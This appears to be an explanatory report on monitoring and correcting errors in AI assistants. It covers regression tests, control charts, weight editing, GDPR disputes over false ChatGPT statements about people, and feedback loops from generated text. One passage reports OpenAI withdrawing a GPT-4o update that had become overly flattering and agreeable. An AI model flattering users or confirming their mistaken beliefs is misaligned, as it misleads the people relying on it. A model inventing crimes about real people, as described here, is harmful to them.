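A change that seems like an improvement can make results worse on a particular task. Commey tested five versions of a prompt on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model extracted data in a fixed format, answered from documents with citations, and followed instructions, with 30 cases for each task. Prompts with stricter rules about the output improved extraction for both models. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, Qwen's passes on the document task fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

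The effects differed between the models and depended on where the rules stood in the prompt, so the result does not mean that generic rules are always harmful. Commey wrote a few cases by hand and expanded them automatically to 30, so they are less varied than 30 separate questions. The document task also tested whether answers had the required content and citations, not whether they were true. Even so, a fall from 87 to 30 percent is far larger than the changes most firms would worry about, and it came from adding text that a developer might consider harmless.

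Suppose a firm uses one system prompt for questions about leave, pensions and expenses. An edit to the expenses instructions can make answers about leave or pensions less accurate, and a combined score can hide the drop. The firm should therefore set a separate release threshold for each subject and rerun all the tests after every edit.

### A control chart for wrong answers

After release, the firm checks a sample of answers each week. The error rate will vary from week to week even if nothing has changed, so the firm needs a rule for when to investigate. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. The chart shows the weekly rate, a centre line at the usual rate p̄, and limits three standard deviations above and below it:

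limits = p̄ ± 3 · √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

Here n is the number of answers checked each week. If 4 percent of answers are usually wrong and the firm checks 500 a week, the standard deviation is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or about 0.88 percentage points. The upper limit is about 6.6 percent and the lower limit about 1.4 percent. The firm expects 20 wrong answers in the sample and investigates if it finds 34 or more. It should also investigate if it finds 6 or fewer, because the checkers may have started to miss errors.

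The wide limits keep false alarms rare, at the price of slow warnings about small changes.

| True error rate | Chance that a week's sample exceeds the upper limit | Average wait for a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 0.2% | About 460 weeks |
| 5% | 4.5% | About 22 weeks |
| 6% | 25% | About 4 weeks |
| 8% | 86% | Just over 1 week |

A chart of all answers can also miss a complete failure on one subject. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions a week, 50 of them from employees asking about parental leave, and an outdated page makes all 50 answers wrong. The overall error rate rises only from 4 to about 4.5 percent, and the chance that the chart signals in a given week is about 1 percent.

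A better way to catch this failure is to ask the live assistant 20 of the leave questions from the test set every morning. The right answers are already known, so software can do most of the comparison, and a broken page shows up within a day. The personnel director has to update the answer key whenever the policy changes, because if the key and the handbook are both out of date, every question will pass.

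### When control limits mislead

Control limits are meaningful only if the process was stable when the firm calculated them, the questions stay comparable, and the check works the same way every week. A factory that makes the same part for years can often meet these conditions, but an assistant may not meet them for more than a few weeks.

Model updates and prompt edits change the process. If a new model lowers the error rate from 4 to 2 percent, the upper limit would fall from 6.6 to 3.9 percent. If the firm kept the old limit, the error rate could double without a signal. The firm therefore has to start a new baseline after each major change, which takes several weeks of data. If it edits the prompt every two weeks, it will never have a baseline and will learn more from testing each edit before release.

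A change in the mix of questions can set off an alarm even when the assistant is no less accurate than before. Suppose 90 percent of questions are routine, with an error rate of 3 percent, and 10 percent are difficult, with an error rate of 13 percent. The overall error rate is 4 percent. If the firm then takes over a foreign company and difficult questions rise to 40 percent, the overall rate becomes 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 13 = 7 percent. This is above the limit, although the error rate for each kind of question is unchanged.

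The overall error rate can also stay flat while the answers get worse. If employees stop asking the difficult questions while the error rate on routine ones rises from 3 to 4 percent, the overall rate stays at 4 percent. To separate the two effects, the firm can chart each kind of question separately, or calculate what the overall rate would have been if the mix had stayed at 90 percent routine and 10 percent difficult questions.

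Changes to the check have a similar effect. At a true error rate of 4 percent, a judge model that flags 85 percent of false answers and 5 percent of true ones flags 8.2 percent of all answers, which is below the upper limit of 11.9 percent. If an updated judge flags 10 percent of true answers, the flagged share rises to 13 percent, above the limit, even though the true error rate has not changed. The firm can guard against this by testing every new version of the judge on the same few hundred answers that people have already checked.

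A judge model also makes it practical to check very large samples, but the formula's limits then become too narrow. With 50,000 answers a week, the upper limit is 4.3 percent, and ordinary differences between weeks, such as a burst of tax questions in spring, will regularly push the rate above it. This happens because the formula allows only for sampling variation and assumes that the underlying rate is constant. With samples this large, it is better to base the limits on how much the weekly rates have varied in the past.

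### How laboratories watch live systems

Model developers face the same difficulties with far more traffic. OpenAI used a judge model with web access to measure its models' error rates on ChatGPT traffic. It reports in its GPT-5 system card (2025) that people who checked the same claims agreed with the judge 75 percent of the time. When staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people had. The published figures compare models at one point in time, so they are closer to a release test than to weekly monitoring.

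Tests before release and user trials can both miss a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the standard tests had looked good, though none of them tested for flattery, and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The fault was in the model's behaviour rather than its facts, but a model that agrees too readily might also confirm an employee's mistaken belief that she gets 20 weeks.

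Quality can fall even when nobody has changed the model or the prompt. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The company decided to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

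A firm using the model would have had trouble detecting the first phase with its own tests. Even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer, an error rate of 4 percent would have risen only to about 4.8 percent, and the rate in a weekly sample of 500 would have crossed the upper limit only about 3 percent of the time. The daily leave questions would have done little better, because 20 questions a day would have hit the fault about once a week. The firm might have put that wrong answer down to chance, since the same question would probably have passed when asked again.

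## Correcting errors that no record holds

Monitoring can reveal that a firm's assistant gives wrong answers about parental leave, but it doesn't correct them. If the handbook gives 12 weeks because an editor mistyped 16, the personnel director can correct the figure, and later searches that find the page will return the right number. If the handbook is correct and the model misread it, the firm has no figure to change. It can delete the wrong answer from the chat history, but the next employee who asks may get the same answer in other words, such as "three months".

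### Five possible repairs

| Repair | What it changes | Effect on reworded questions | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the document | The source text | Works if the search step finds the page | Little, if the new text is right |
| Add a retrieved correction | The search index, which gains a short note | Works if the search step finds the note | The note may go out of date |
| Filter the output | The text that the user sees | Catches only wordings the filter recognises | It may block true statements |
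| Train the model further | Many weights | Often works, but needs testing | Answers on other subjects may change |
| Edit specific weights | A few chosen parts of the model | Varies with the method | Damage can build up over many edits |

Correcting the document guarantees only that the source no longer contains the false figure. The model may still misread the new one.

A retrieved correction is a note written for the search step to find, such as "Staff with a year's service get 16 weeks, and newer staff get 12." It can prevent a generation error without changing the model. Such notes should work well once the model receives them, as current pages did in Walters and colleagues' test. The bigger risk is that the search step misses the note when an employee words her question unusually. The firm could put every correction into every prompt, but 1,000 notes of 30 tokens each would add 30,000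 tokens, and Roig found that models make more errors when they receive more text.

A filter can guarantee that certain words never reach the user, but other words can still convey the same meaning. If the firm blocks "12 weeks" in answers about parental leave, "three months" and "84 days" still get through. The filter also blocks the right answer for first-year staff, who do get 12 weeks. A better filter would look up each employee's entitlement in the personnel table, but a system that can do that could give the employee the right figure directly.

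Further training can teach a model a new fact, and how well this works depends partly on how the training text presents the fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compared isolated statements with short stories that give the fact a context, and the stories worked better in every comparison. When the researchers added the facts in five batches, the model gradually got worse at the earlier facts, though the drop was modest. A firm that retrains after each policy change therefore has to keep testing its old corrections.

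Policies are also harder to teach than simple facts. Many methods require a fact in three parts, such as a country, an office and the person who holds it. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that such methods failed on free-form text. The paper's method, which trains the model to reason with the new information, stayed above 80 percent accuracy. This is a clear improvement, but a firm would not accept a correction that fails in up to one answer in five.

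### How editing the weights works

Editing specific weights comes closest to correcting a field in a database. At certain points in its computation, a language model multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents the subject of the text so far, by a matrix of weights W. The result, Wk, influences which words come next. To change a fact, the software finds a layer where this step matters, calculates the result v that would lead to the new answer, and alters W so that k produces v. The simplest formula is

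W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit succeeds for the original question. Any other question has its own list of numbers q, and its result changes by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

The last fraction measures how far q overlaps with k. It should be close to 1 for a rewording, so that the correction carries over, and close to 0 for every other question. If it is 0.9 for a rewording and 0.3 for a question about sick leave, the rewording receives 90 percent of the change and the sick leave question receives 30 percent. Published methods use more elaborate formulas to protect other facts, but the overlap that spreads a correction to rewordings can also spread it to questions where it does harm.

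Researchers therefore test edits in three ways. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates them with an edit that changes a model's answer about who is president of Mexico to Claudia Sheinbaum. Reliability is the share of direct questions that get the new answer. Generality is the share of reworded questions that get it. Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same.

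These tests can miss damage. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) counts an unrelated answer as preserved if it is still the model's most likely one, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) uses a similar measure. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.4, and no other answer is above 0.35. The locality score is still perfect, but a system that samples its answers will get this question wrong 60 percent of the time.

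An edit may also fail to reach facts that follow from the new one. Once a model has learned that leave lasts 16 weeks, it should work out that leave starting on 1 March ends around 21 June. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested such consequences in two models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Even after successful edits, one model scored 0.33 out of 1 on logically related facts and the other 0.50. The test used well-known people and places, which are hard to edit, and ordinary language models may do better. A database that stores both the length of the leave and the end date has the same problem, but its designer can make the software calculate one from the other.

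### Damage from many edits

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested models after 1,000 edits in a row, a number that a firm making five edits every working day would reach in 40 weeks. In three of the five combinations of model and method, the model fell to chance level on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even though Anand used the settings that the methods' developers had published. Yet every edit counted as a success, and locality looked good.

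A gentler editing method left the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged to four decimal places but changed how the model used documents. Anand gave the model passages that contradicted its stored answers and measured how strongly it favored its own answer over the passage's. Before editing, this preference varied widely between facts, so the model kept some answers and easily gave up others. After editing, the variation fell by 36 percent, even though Anand measured it only on facts that nobody had edited. This is a serious side effect for a RAG system, because every answer depends on how much weight the model gives the passages it receives.

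The experiment covered only a few combinations, and newer editing methods may do less harm. Still, a company has little reason to edit its assistant's weights, because it can usually add a note to the index instead and delete the note when the policy changes again. Developers have more reason to change the weights when a model makes false statements about people who have no control over how others use the model.

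### The right to have personal data corrected

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose of the processing. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased in certain cases. If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, for example, she can show her passport and a clerk can correct the field in her record.

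In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).

A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a much more harmful statement. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly included his home town and the number and gender of his children. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and retrain the model, and suggested a fine.

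OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped accusing Holmen once it began searching the web for information about people, so retrieval seems to have worked in his case. But noyb objects that the false data may still be in the system. This objection is less convincing for an invented crime than for one copied from a source, because the accusation may never have been in the training text. noyb's better argument is that OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations by default, so the false story could have entered the data later, and Holmen has no way to check whether it did.

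Even OpenAI has trouble finding what its training data contain about a person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch complaint about access to personal data, which the Commission settled. In that case, OpenAI explained that its training data have no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier such as an e-mail address, but this would not find every mention of the person. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training.

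### What regulators have decided

As of late 2026, no authority had decided either of noyb's complaints. The Austrian authority concluded that it could not decide the first one alone, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the complaint had reached the Irish commission by January 2025. The commission also took over Holmen's case, because OpenAI's European base is in Ireland.

A taskforce of European data protection authorities gave the clearest official position in its preliminary views, reported in May 2024. According to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, it accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train the model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it also thought users were likely to take the answers as accurate. It therefore considered warnings to users helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (Varley, 2024,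 *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*). Darapaneni and colleagues add that the taskforce did not think the technical difficulty of preventing false output excuses a company from the duty of accuracy.

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only final GDPR enforcement decision of its kind in Europe. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Irish Data Protection Commission had jurisdiction. The alleged breaches, which the court did not examine, concerned matters such as age checks and the legal basis for training. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) does not list inaccuracy among them.

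Accuracy is also less prominent than other duties in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of supervising AI products. Its chapter on data protection has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy.

### Is a false output inaccurate data?

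The argument that ChatGPT's statement about Holmen is inaccurate personal data starts from the GDPR's definition of personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. The information does not have to be true or come from a source. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a script were the candidate's personal data, although the candidate had supplied only the answers. ChatGPT's statement named Holmen and described his family. OpenAI's software produced it automatically, and the GDPR covers automated processing whether or not the result goes into a file. Since the statement was false, it was inaccurate personal data.

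The reply is that the model does not store the accusation as a fact. It assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and the accusation was one draw from them. Another user might have read that Holmen was a teacher. The law judges accuracy by the purpose of processing, and a model's purpose is to produce plausible text. Users have also seen a warning that the model can be wrong. Darapaneni and colleagues report that a Georgia court accepted a similar point about warnings when it rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI in 2025.

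In the October 2026 article *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen takes a position between the two, arguing that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. If someone asks for a crime story with Holmen as the villain, readers know that the murders are invented, but someone who asks who Holmen is has reason to take the answer as information about him.

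This test works better than asking whether the model stored the fact. A reader sees a definite accusation, which is just as false if the model rarely makes it. The probability matters more for how often the accusation does harm. If the model makes the accusation in one answer out of 50, and 100 people ask about Holmen, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them will read it.

A clerk can open a database and see that a date of birth has been corrected. To check a repaired model, a tester has to ask about Holmen repeatedly, and 300 answers without the accusation rule out only rates above about 1 percent. Those answers are also weak evidence of how the model responds to questions that are worded differently or asked in other languages. Correction would then mean getting the rate of false accusations below some limit, which the GDPR does not set.

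Whether a model stores an error can depend on the error. European regulators say that a model's personal data content must be assessed case by case, according to whether someone can extract the data. If a model gives the same wrong date of birth every time, it has in practice stored that date. If it gives a different date each time, nobody can identify a stored value, and the useful correction would be to make the model answer "I don't know".

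Darapaneni and colleagues call it an open question whether a filter can satisfy the accuracy principle. noyb says it cannot, because the company would still process the false data internally. That objection applies to a false sentence in the training data, which the company could delete. If an accusation exists only when the model generates it, keeping it from appearing removes the harm. But a filter that blocks Holmen's name would also block true statements about him and about anyone with the same name, and a filter that recognises only the exact accusation would miss rewordings.

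India's data protection law instead imposes a duty of accuracy when personal data are likely to be used for a decision that affects the person. This would cover a false statement in a loan assessment, but it might not help Holmen, who feared what people would believe about him.

### Correcting what government publishes

The United States has a correction procedure that also covers facts unrelated to any particular person. The Information Quality Act of 2000 requires federal agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information they publish and to let affected people seek and obtain corrections.

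According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), objectivity requires agencies to present information accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, and requires the information itself to be accurate, reliable and unbiased. Utility means usefulness to the intended users, which is close to fitness for use, and integrity means protection from unauthorised changes.

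People can ask an agency to correct a false statement, a wrong attribution, faulty data or a misused statistical method, but they cannot use the procedure to reopen a policy debate. The agency decides how much correction is appropriate, and an errata sheet is often enough. It may answer a request briefly if it has already dealt with the same point in a public consultation. It may also presume that information is objective if outside experts have formally reviewed it.

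This procedure fits invented references well, since they are wrong attributions in published documents. The 2025 report of the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, a presidential commission on children's health, cited studies that do not exist. The White House replaced the report after journalists exposed the problem. That correction did not depend on the Act, but someone could have used the Act to request it without showing whether a person or a model had invented the studies.

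An agency that deletes a false citation also has to change the claim if nothing else supports it. The Office of Management and Budget notes that a new analysis with significant effects on policy may need further steps. Peer review is weak evidence of objectivity here unless the reviewers looked up the references.

The Act suits a chatbot on an agency's website less well. The original guidelines do not cover correspondence with individuals, and an agency could argue that a chatbot's answers are correspondence. Even if the Act applied, an errata sheet could correct one answer about a tax deadline, but the chatbot might still repeat the mistake to the next visitor in different words.

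### When a generated answer becomes a record

Generated text becomes much easier to correct once someone saves it, but it can also do more harm. Suppose a model drafts a note after a medical appointment and writes that the patient has no allergies, although she said she was allergic to penicillin. If the doctor saves the note without noticing the mistake, it becomes part of the patient's record. Every later doctor may read it, and software may copy it into referral letters. The hospital can now correct the sentence in one place, and the patient can demand that it does so, but someone has to notice the mistake and find the copies.

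Darapaneni and colleagues ask when an organisation should start to govern generated text as data, and find that the answer depends on the purpose. For defamation, creating the statement is enough. For evidence in court, stored outputs can count as records even if nobody relied on them. For accountability, the key moment is when someone acts on the text. They argue that governing every output from its creation would be unworkable, because systems generate millions that nobody relies on. For data quality, a practical time to start is when someone saves the text where other people or systems will use it.

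A check at that moment can prevent many errors, as human review did for medical notes produced by speech recognition. It may work less well when a language model drafts the whole note, because the model can add a symptom that nobody mentioned. Omissions are harder to catch, and both checklist methods that Fox and colleagues tested missed most of them. A clinic should therefore compare a sample of its own drafts with recordings of the appointments before relying on review.

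Errors can also multiply when an assistant uses its own saved answers as sources. Suppose it makes a new error in a share e of its answers, and a share r of its answers rely on a saved answer, whose errors it always repeats. If this continues for long enough, the overall error rate x settles where x = e + r(1 − e)x, so that

x = e / (1 − r(1 − e))

The table uses a 4 percent rate of new errors. In the last column, a reviewer catches 80 percent of wrong answers and discards them before anyone saves them.

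| Answers that rely on saved answers | Error rate without a check | Error rate with a check before saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 17.2% | 4.8% |

An imperfect check thus prevents most of the increase. Measuring groundedness would not reveal the problem, because the saved answers do support the new ones.

Keeping generated text out of authoritative sources prevents the loop altogether. The firm can keep saved answers in a separate collection that the search step does not use as evidence. Before adding a generated summary of the leave rules to the handbook, the personnel director checks it against the policy, and she is then responsible for it as she is for any other page. This is less convenient because employees cannot reuse a good answer until someone has approved it.

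Labels make such a rule enforceable. Each saved text needs a label that lists the model's version, the sources it used, the date, and the name of anyone who checked the text. The label has to stay with the text when someone copies it, and anyone who approves the text should add their name without removing the rest of the label. When the leave policy changes, the steward can then find every summary that depends on the old version.

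Some systems also save text that nobody chose to keep. An assistant with memory may note that an employee gets 12 weeks of leave and use the note in a conversation months later. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that most organisations have no rule for how long to keep such notes. The steward who corrects the handbook would have to correct them too, or the assistant may keep giving the employee the old figure.

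### Training new models on generated text

Saved text can also end up in the training data of later models. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models trained repeatedly on generated text gradually lost skills, a decline known as model collapse.

Generated documents can lose a fact without containing a false statement. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions that part-time staff get the same leave as everyone else. A model learns this frequency perfectly and generates 1,000 new documents. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions part-time staff, since 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. If none does, a new model trained only on those documents cannot learn the rule, and neither can any model trained on its output. A steward who checked every document for accuracy would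 find nothing wrong, because the fault is that the rule is missing from the whole collection.

Generated data is dangerous when its use is uncontrolled, but it can also be valuable. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which checking that generated examples were correct mattered as much for a model's performance as having more of them. They recommend measuring both the validity and the diversity of generated data before training, instead of waiting to see how the new model performs. Many such checks use another language model as the judge, which introduces that model's biases. Developers can also keep the original documents in the training set, so that a rule about part-time staff does not depend on a model repeating it, but they need to know which documents are the originals.
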